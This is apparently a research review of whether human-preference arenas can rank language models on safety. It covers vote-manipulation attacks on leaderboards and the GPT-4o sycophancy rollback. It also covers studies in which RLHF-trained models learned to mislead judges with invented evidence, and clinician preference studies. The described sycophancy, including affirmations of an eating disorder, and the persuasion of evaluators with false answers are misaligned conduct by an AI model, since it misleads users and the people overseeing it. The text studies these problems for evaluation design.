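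These gains are probably overstated. The researchers included any language with at least 20 battles, so a model's best language may partly reflect luck, and copying the battles repeats that luck thousands of times. New battles in Hungarian might go differently. The gains tended to be larger where the model's best language had fewer battles. But the attack doesn't seem to depend only on small samples, because models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by broader traits, such as creativity or mathematics.

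Attackers can also enter copies of a model that the favourite does unusually well against, which gives the favourite more easy wins. Adding ten copies raised one model from 19th place to fourth. A developer would have to get the copies onto the leaderboard, and the operators could refuse to accept many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

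The researchers also repeated the older kind of attack with false votes. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. This figure holds only if the attacker can recognize the models. In a separate test on ordinary prompts, their methods identified most open-weight models with over 80% precision, but GPT models with only about 40% to 50%. Guessing would have given 25%. The 95% accuracy in the earlier study suggests that hand-picked prompts make recognition easier.

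Fleisig and colleagues know of no protection on current leaderboards against hand-picked prompts or added models. They didn't try any of their attacks on a live ranking.

### How easily a safety ranking would move

These results suggest that a small safety ranking would be easier to manipulate than Arena's main leaderboard, though none of these researchers attacked a safety ranking. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. If 2,000 false votes can move a model two or three places among 100,000 votes, about 200 should do the same among 10,000.

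Close scores would make manipulation even easier. In the simulations of false votes, models with many rivals just above them moved the most, because a small increase in score took them past several at once. The leading models on a safety ranking could easily be this close if all of them fail rarely.

Suppose again that voters comparing two models notice every failure, vote against it, and otherwise split evenly. The number of false votes needed to erase the safer model's lead is then the number of honest votes multiplied by the difference between the failure rates. With failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, that is about one false vote for every 100 honest ones. Even after 39,000 battles between the two models, 386 false votes would bring them level.

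More difficult prompts would make the ranking harder to manipulate. If one model fails on 1 prompt in 500 and the other on 1 in 5, an attacker needs about 20 false votes for every 100 honest ones. But the arena's operators might stop collecting votes after a few hundred because the result already looked clear. With only 100 honest votes, about 20 false ones would be enough, and one person could cast those in an afternoon.

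Careless votes would do less damage. If 10% of voters chose at random, the safer model's margin would shrink by a tenth, and confirming its lead would take about 23% more votes. The order of the two models would stay the same on average.

Blinding may also work less well on a safety ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that requests for harmful content were among the prompts that made models easiest to tell apart. This is probably because each developer's models refuse in their own way. An employee who knows how the company's model refuses requests might be able to recognize it without a classifier.

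Hand-picked prompts could be the hardest problem for a safety ranking that lets voters write their own prompts. A developer usually knows which attacks its model resists. Its supporters could send those attacks repeatedly, vote honestly, and raise the model's score without making it safer. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that repeating one kind of attack would gain little. The operators would then have to decide which kinds of harm form a group and whether a rare but catastrophic harm should count as much as a common, minor one.

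## The GPT-4o update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

Votes can favour a worse model even when nobody cheats and the prompts are ordinary. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with a small number of users, and they liked it. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic: the model agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

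### A new training signal and a favourable test

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. In the relevant stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

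The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests and in an A/B test, which gave it to a few users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval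 more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relates an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

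OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. With these measures, OpenAI in effect admitted that user preference can't settle whether a model is fit for release.

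Users eventually objected, which is evidence that people can recognize sycophancy. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery that pleases someone at first may annoy them after a few days of it, and most arena battles end long before then.

### Why product feedback is relevant to an arena

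OpenAI collected this feedback in ChatGPT, not on an arena. A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, and ChatGPT users know whose product they are using. OpenAI also used these ratings in training, while an arena only has to publish a ranking. The company released no win rates from its A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update.

In both an arena and OpenAI's user feedback, the person who asked the question judges the answer, usually at once and on whatever grounds they like, and the judgements are then added up. The side-by-side comparisons in OpenAI's A/B test were close to arena battles. Arena votes can also shape a model, much as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did, if a developer trains on them or tests 27 private variants and releases the one voters prefer.

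### How much people like being agreed with

The best controlled evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.

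| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts with a verdict against the poster | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful actions | – | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Its charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, so the 49% appears to mean percentage points, and the table's 87% is the human rate plus 49 points. The rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. On the general requests, the typical model did so for 885 of 3,027 questions, so the 87% overstates how one-sided the models were overall. The Reddit figure is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts.

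In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted the causal findings but questioned the method and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect different things from an adviser and an assistant. Strangers on the internet may also be harsher than friends. The result held when crowdworkers supplied the baseline instead of Reddit users, but that baseline also came from strangers.

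The experiments on people don't depend on that baseline. In two of them, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

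A rough conversion to Elo points suggests that this preference could change a ranking. In the live chats, the sycophantic model's quality rating was 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.66. With 800 people, an interval that wide implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic model would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 64 Elo points. If one arena prompt in ten concerned a personal conflict and the models were otherwise equal, the sycophantic one would lead by about 6 points overall, which is more than the usual margin of error for a leading model on Arena.

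Each participant in those experiments used only one model, whereas an arena voter sees two answers and might notice the flattery by contrast. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to that situation. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, against 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Being able to compare the AIs didn't remove the preference for sycophancy, although nearly half the participants chose another AI.

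Asking people to vote for the more honest answer might not help much. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants in the Cheng study rated the sycophantic and critical models as equally objective. The flattery was often in neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. A model gave a reply with no factual claim that a voter could look up, saying that the behaviour seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

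People do complain about sycophancy when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in 9.5% of the online discussions it analysed, though other users welcomed the validation, and some compared it to therapy. Developers also face pressure to keep their models warm. In November 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5.1 more conversational, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had openly rebelled when ChatGPT's personality changed. But Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content and found that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right participants felt. A model could therefore be friendly while telling people they were wrong, but the ratings suggest that it would lose votes to a friendly model that agreed with them.

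### Confidence hides errors

Whether someone behaved badly is partly a matter of opinion, so the sycophancy experiments provide little evidence about plain factual errors. In an older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 on any grounds they liked, and another group marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

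The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and carefully checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer sounded authoritative. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, even though the cautious answers had fewer by the researchers' count. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. On this evidence, voters asked to rank two versions of the same model by factual accuracy could put the less accurate one first.

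The researchers acknowledge that they weren't neutral checkers, and the models are now very old. The study found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it, but this may be because good answers sound more assured.

Correcting for assertiveness, as Arena does for length, would remove the average advantage of sounding sure. It wouldn't identify which confident answers were false, because the voters who missed those errors never recorded them. It could also penalize honesty. If a model sounds confident only when it has good grounds, its tone is accurate information about how well supported an answer is, and the correction would treat that tone as mere style.

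### Judges and a model trained on arena votes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained to give answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model, similar to Anthropic's preference models, scores the answers. In one experiment, they trained the reward model on Chatbot Arena votes. The language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice.

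The researchers showed the model's arguments to 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage, had three minutes to judge, and received a bonus for judging correctly. They approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model argued more consistently, and the statistics or quotations it invented were more convincing.

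Training had a similar effect with code. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests, and this training increased the share of faulty programs that the students accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs.

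The main challenge came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the model had little to learn except how to sound persuasive.

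When the critics supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Shortening the text again removed most of that gain but didn't reproduce the original decline in accuracy, so the shortened text alone can't explain the decline. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say that developers often truncate text and that people with limited time can't check a long article either.

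The critics seem right that the experiment overstates what competent training would do. They don't dispute that rewarding human approval can encourage misleading answers, and they cite user feedback in real products as a case where it has. They also didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that matters most for an arena remains largely unchallenged. Experienced readers with the passage in front of them accepted most of the model's persuasive wrong answers, however it came to write them. The reply about busy readers is a weak defence of the training set-up, but it describes arena voters rather well.

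### How many errors voters must notice

Voters can reward only what they can see, and a confident false answer can look exactly like a confident true one. Votes may still be useful, depending on how often voters notice that an answer is false.

Suppose two models answer 100 factual questions, and both get 70 right in equally good prose. On the other 30, model A admits that it doesn't know and model B makes something up. Voters split evenly on the first 70. On the rest they choose A if they notice the invention and B if they don't. If d is the share of inventions they notice, then

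P(A beats B) = 0.35 + 0.30 × d

The honest model comes out ahead only if voters notice more than half. Taking the share of wrong answers that Wen's judges rejected as a stand-in for d gives these results:

| Task | Wrong answers rejected | Wins for A | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, before training | 53.3% | 51.0% | 7 |
| Passage questions, after training on arena votes | 29.8% | 43.9% | −42 |
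| Programs, before training | 70.4% | 56.1% | 43 |
| Programs, after training | 52.1% | 50.6% | 4 |

The comparison is loose, because those judges saw one answer at a time and random guessing would have rejected half of the answers. Still, the same kind of judge could rank the honest model first or second, depending on how well the other model had learned to persuade. An arena whose votes help train models may therefore become a worse test of honesty over time, even if its voters stay just as careful.

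### Would experts, time or sources fix it?

Expertise helps somewhat. When the Berkeley students rejudged Chatbot Arena battles with a search engine, the stronger model's lead widened, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its A/B test had not detected. But the testers couldn't say what was wrong, and the programmers in Wen's study accepted nearly half of the faulty programs even though they could run them.

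More time probably helps more. The correct answers in the passage experiment came from three to five people per question who had no time limit, so careful readers can settle such questions. But a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read. The 39,000 votes needed to separate failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would therefore take nearly 10,000 hours of reading, not counting time spent checking the arguments.

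Sources help judges assess accuracy if the judges use them. Giving the reward model the full passage was one of the changes that made training teach accuracy instead of persuasion. Wen's human judges also had the passage, but in three minutes they couldn't always catch a quotation that was invented or taken out of context. Many prompts also have no source to check, such as a question about whether a user treated a girlfriend fairly.

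For sycophancy, changing who votes may do more than any of these. The Reddit users had no special training and read only the poster's own account of the conflict, which was presumably favourable. But they had no personal stake in the answer, and they saw the fault that the models excused in half the cases. An arena could gain some of that detachment by having people other than the user judge the answers, which would also help with refusals. But users would have to consent to sharing conversations about breakups and family quarrels with strangers.

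## Medical answers: preference compared with clinical safety

Clinicians can grade the safety of a medical answer as well as vote on it, so medicine is a good field for testing whether expert votes measure safety. Some developers assume they do; *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes doctors' preferences as a way to assess both the safety and the usefulness of medical models. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, compared clinicians' votes with their safety grades and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. The ranking of models in their study does look unrelated to safety, but clinicians seldom chose an answer they had graded as less safe.

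### Votes and grades on the same answers

The data come from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate language models. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries cast 26,804 votes comparing answers from unnamed models. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and included patient cases, questions about treatment and requests to interpret test results.

Clinicians also graded answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. Harmlessness meant avoiding dangerous recommendations, and accuracy meant factual correctness and agreement with current guidelines. A grade of −1 meant that the answer could mislead or left out something important, and −2 meant that it was dangerous or seriously misleading. The researchers counted both grades as failures. They evaluated 13 models and give full results for 12:

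| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Rank on harmlessness | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 12 | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 3 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 1 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 5 | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash* | 0.23 | 14.9% | 7 | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large* | 0.15 | 15.7% | 9 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 0.02 | 15.6% | 8 | 37.5% |
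| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max* | −0.08 | 17.7% | 11 | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 6 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 2 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o* | −0.70 | 15.7% | 9 | 35.4% |

\* Also evaluated on images of electrocardiograms (ECGs).

The paper's main example compares GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked first and second on preference. GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini. Their preference intervals overlap, and by the usual Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-OSS would beat Gemini only about 52% of the time. A hospital that picked the top-ranked model on preference alone would therefore accept two and a half times as many harmlessness failures for a negligible gain in preference. The paper doesn't show any individual pair of answers in which the less safe one won.

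### A weak correlation and unequal tasks

Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but they don't make clear whether they measured preference by score or by rank. The minus sign means that more popular models failed less often if they used scores, but more often if they used ranks, with 1 as the best. They presumably intended the second reading.

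The results in the table don't reproduce that figure under either reading. The correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, so the two are practically unrelated. But 12 models are too few to be sure of this, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.53. Tens of thousands of votes make each model's preference score more precise, but they don't add models to the comparison.

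A more serious problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the models didn't all get the same tasks. Five models also had to interpret ECGs, and those five have the highest rates of accuracy failures. Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, so a difficult case needn't lower either one's win rate, but it can raise both failure rates. A model that got harder cases could therefore rank high on preference and low on safety, even if every clinician always voted for the safer answer.

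The relationship between preference and harmlessness failures is still unclear without the five models that interpreted ECGs. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.22, meaning the more popular models tended to have slightly more failures. The seven may also have had different mixes of text prompts.

### How often the less safe answer won

The researchers avoid this problem when they compare the two answers within each vote. They had the necessary grades for 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total. Subtracting their published rates from one another gives the full breakdown:

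| Criterion | Chosen answer graded better | Equal | Chosen answer graded worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

When the harmlessness grades differed, the clinician chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time. When the accuracy grades differed, the clinician chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. The clinician's choices therefore agreed with the grades much more closely than the paper's title suggests.

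Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that in 46% of votes, the preferred answer was not graded better on harmlessness than the other. This includes the 42% of votes in which both answers got the same grade. Choosing the clearer of two safe answers is not a mistake, but a vote between two dangerous answers also produces a winner.

Equal grades also help explain how careful votes can rank a less safe model higher. Imagine 100 battles in which clinicians grade model B's answer as more harmless in 34, model A's as more harmless in 24, and the two as equal in 42. If they choose the more harmless answer 93% of the time when the grades differ, A wins about 25 of those 58 battles. If A writes more clearly and wins 65% of the battles graded equal, it gets another 27 wins. A then beats B 52 to 48, although B gave the more harmless answer more often.

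The 93% may be too high, however, because the same clinician voted and graded. Someone who has decided that an answer is better may grade it more generously on everything, including safety. Independent graders would have been a stricter test.

### What predicted a win

The researchers attribute this to the forced choice, which combines several criteria into one judgment. A clinician who finds one answer safer and the other clearer has to decide whether safety or clarity matters more, and the vote records only which answer they chose.

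To see which qualities mattered, the researchers predicted votes from three groups of features. They measured each group by McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 if they predict every vote. It was 0.551 for grades of accuracy and harmlessness, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features. For refusals and escalation (directing the patient to more urgent or specialized care), it was 0.0002.

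According to the paper, surface features outweigh safety, but the difference is small and the two overlap heavily. All the features together scored 0.731, about 0.18 more than the safety grades alone and about 0.14 more than the surface features alone. Answers that clinicians graded as safer also tended to get good grades for clarity and completeness.

Completeness may also be more than a surface feature in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in models' medical advice. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may be choosing the one that mentions an essential test.

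The role of answer length is less clear. In MOOVE, winning answers were longer on average, and longer answers failed about twice as often as shorter ones. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, but they may also be responses to harder cases. Across models, preference correlated with accuracy when answers were short (0.62) but hardly at all when they were long (0.01). Clinicians may find it harder to check every claim in a long answer.

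Refusals and escalation were too rare to show whether clinicians prefer less cautious answers. When the researchers split the data by prompt length, refusals and escalation each appeared in less than 2% of answers.

### How reliable the safety grades are

Clinicians agreed moderately well on harmlessness, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, but less well on accuracy. Klug, Burger and colleagues found only fair agreement between clinicians in a separate evaluation of a medical model for intensive care (*Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*). Errors in the grades could therefore explain part of any disagreement between votes and grades.

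The definition of failure also covers both dangerous answers and those with notable problems, so GPT-OSS's 18.0% failure rate isn't the share of its answers that would injure a patient. The paper reports harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% for shorter prompts and 36.9% for longer ones, but none of the 12 models has an overall rate above 18.0%. The two analyses evidently used different data or definitions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

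*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, used 18,685 votes and reached the same conclusion. It drew on the same platform and apparently the same clinicians, so it isn't an independent replication.

The clinicians judged the models' responses to written cases and questions. This format gives little evidence about how a model behaves when a patient's condition changes or a doctor challenges its advice. The study also did not follow any patients, so the grades reflect expected rather than actual harm.

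### Other comparisons by clinicians

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. In its arena, clinicians ask their own questions, and about 20% of the conversations continued for more than one turn before the vote. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models.

Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of those votes. About a third mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy or clinical validity. Accuracy may have come up less often because both answers were often accurate, not because it mattered less. Controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking little, and scores with and without these controls had a correlation of 0.96. But MedArena has no separate safety grades, and its creators acknowledge that voters could favour persuasive but wrong answers.

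Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked doctors to vote on each quality separately. The questions came from doctors who use OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, and 149 doctors judged answers in their own specialties. They compared OpenEvidence with three general models, in 1,156 pairs, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. These are two of the results from the main analysis, which gives each system's win rate minus its loss rate:

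| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

Doctors could evidently separate these qualities to some extent, because Claude and Gemini were about equal on accuracy but not on usefulness. Voting on each quality separately didn't remove the effect of length. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs. None of the five questions was about harm.

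OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the authors have no affiliation with the company. Its tool still came first among doctors without an OpenEvidence account and on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, but by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues also cite a study in which 12 doctors graded answers one at a time and general models did better than specialized tools, including OpenEvidence. That study used questions from a version of ChatGPT for organizations, so the different questions, as well as the grading method, may explain the opposite result.

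NOHARM provides some evidence that doctors' preference for a specialized tool is consistent with safety. Wu and colleagues took 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three doctors rated how much good or harm each action would do. An automated grader then checked which actions each model recommended and which it left out. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates. These results agree only roughly with the OpenEvidence study, since the two used different questions and NOHARM reports on the tools as a group.

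A general judgement of an answer can miss a hazard. In a smaller comparison, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, cancer specialists rated the medical adequacy of advice from gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, and the ratings did not differ significantly. But the specialists reported something potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b, even though gemma-3-12b had the higher median rating for adequacy. The specialists gave ratings rather than pairwise votes, but a voter asked only to choose the better answer could overlook the same difference in hazards.

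There is also some evidence that clinicians' judgements can make models safer. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, reports that a model trained on evaluations from 241 clinicians improved on 11 dimensions, including safety. This is the hospital's own claim, and it does not include failure rates.

### Designing an arena of experts

An arena of clinicians should ask about harm directly and keep the answer separate from the vote. As a partial remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote whenever the clinician graded the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the ranking. This changed the order of the models, but it could have affected at most about 6% of the graded votes. Reversing votes also doesn't help when both answers are equally dangerous.

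Measuring failure rates would be more informative than collecting votes and would take less work. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that fails 7.2% of the time from one that fails 18.0% of the time, an arena would need about 145 graded answers from each model. With votes alone, it would need about 670 battles, each with two answers to read, even if clinicians noticed every failure and otherwise split their votes evenly.

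Expert votes are scarce. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the evaluation. But replacing the experts with model judges could introduce new errors. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers as a judge, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the doctors' rankings. NOHARM's automated grader has an easier task. It checks whether an answer includes actions that doctors have already rated, and its results agreed closely with doctors' own checks. Comparing answers with a list of rated actions can also reveal that both left out the same essential test, which a voter might never notice.

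NOHARM also compares the models with an absolute baseline of doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of its cases, more than following any model's advice. An arena could report failure rates against a similar baseline.

The results of a medical arena may not apply to other kinds of safety. Doctors usually need complete answers, so a preference for detail can favour the safer model. When a user asks for help planning an attack, more detail can make an answer more dangerous. OpenAI's expert red-teamers judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3, and OpenAI attributed this partly to the level of detail in the answers.

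## HUMAINE: a recruited panel that votes on trust, ethics and safety

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't experts on the subject, and they probably don't have much in common with the hobbyists and researchers who vote on Chatbot Arena. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, built an arena called HUMAINE, where a panel of ordinary adults votes on which model is better overall and casts a separate vote on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that 65% of the trust, ethics and safety votes were ties, compared with 10% of the overall votes.

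### Five verdicts on each conversation

Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. It filled quotas for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. People could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part up to three times.

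Participants chose a topic from their own lives and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at the same time. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. They then answered five questions by choosing one model or a tie. A language model checked for one-word or copied messages and warned the people who sent them. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample.

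This design avoids some weaknesses of an open arena. A developer's employees can't simply visit the site and vote for their own model, and nobody votes after a single glance. But participants choose the prompts, so few conversations are likely to test how a model handles a dangerous request.

Recruiting people also costs money. Prolific paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or about £2.25 per comparison. At that rate, participants' pay would have been about £54,000 for the study's roughly 24,000 comparisons, and would be nearly £88,000 for the 39,000 battles needed to distinguish failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 in a single pair of models.

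### From verdicts to population scores

HUMAINE uses Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model, with its separate term for ties. Let h be model A's advantage over model B for a particular participant. Then

P(A wins) = e^h / Z

P(tie) = v / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−h) / Z

where Z = e^h + e^(−h) + v makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The number v measures how readily people call a tie, and each of the five questions has its own v. For two equally good models, the chance of a tie is v / (2 + v). A tie rate of 10% would need a v of about 0.22, and a rate of 65% would need about 3.7.

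The advantage h combines the difference between the models' general scores with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic group and politics. The researchers use a Bayesian fit, which initially assumes that these adjustments are small and increases them only as far as the votes justify. Estimates for a group with few votes therefore stay close to the average. The fit gives a range of plausible scores for each model, from which the researchers calculate the probability that it ranks first. That probability was 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the overall verdict.

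The researchers then reweight the scores to match census figures. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles among people under 35, 50% in the middle age band and 40% among people over 55. If each band supplies a third of the votes, the model's average is 50%. Reweighting to match a population that is 25% young, 35% middle-aged and 40% older lowers the average to 48.5%.

Reweighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they left out gender, education and socioeconomic status. People who take paid studies online may also differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. A 70-year-old on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds, and giving that person's vote more weight doesn't correct for the difference.

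### Why most verdicts on trust were ties

| Question | Ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

The tie rate for the remaining question, about how smoothly a model handled the conversation, also fell between those for the overall and trust questions. All five verdicts came from the same conversations, so the choice of models or participants can't explain the differences. The tie rates may all be higher than in other arenas, though, because HUMAINE's software tends to select pairs of models whose result is hard to predict.

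With so many ties, the trust verdicts provide little evidence for a ranking. About 8,400 of them had a winner, compared with about 21,600 of the overall verdicts. The 28 models form 378 pairs, so each pair has an average of 22 decisive trust verdicts.

The ties might mean that the models were about equally safe. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the leaderboard, suggests that the top models may have reached a similar baseline, which is plausible for everyday questions. But HUMAINE's public data also include small models such as Mistral Nemo and Command R7B, and models that are equally safe on a question about cooking may behave very differently when someone asks for help with a weapon.

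Prolific also suggests that trust, ethics and safety often didn't apply to the conversations. That fits the fact that 71.5% of them were requests for information. Someone comparing two explanations of the offside rule, for example, has little reason to call either model safer. The most common subject was health, at 12.9%, followed by sport, technology and cooking.

Or participants may have been unable to judge. Petrova and colleagues also allow for this, and it is likely in at least some cases, since crowdworkers in earlier studies often missed factual errors in confident answers. A participant who can't tell which health advice is safer may reasonably choose a tie, even if one answer is dangerous.

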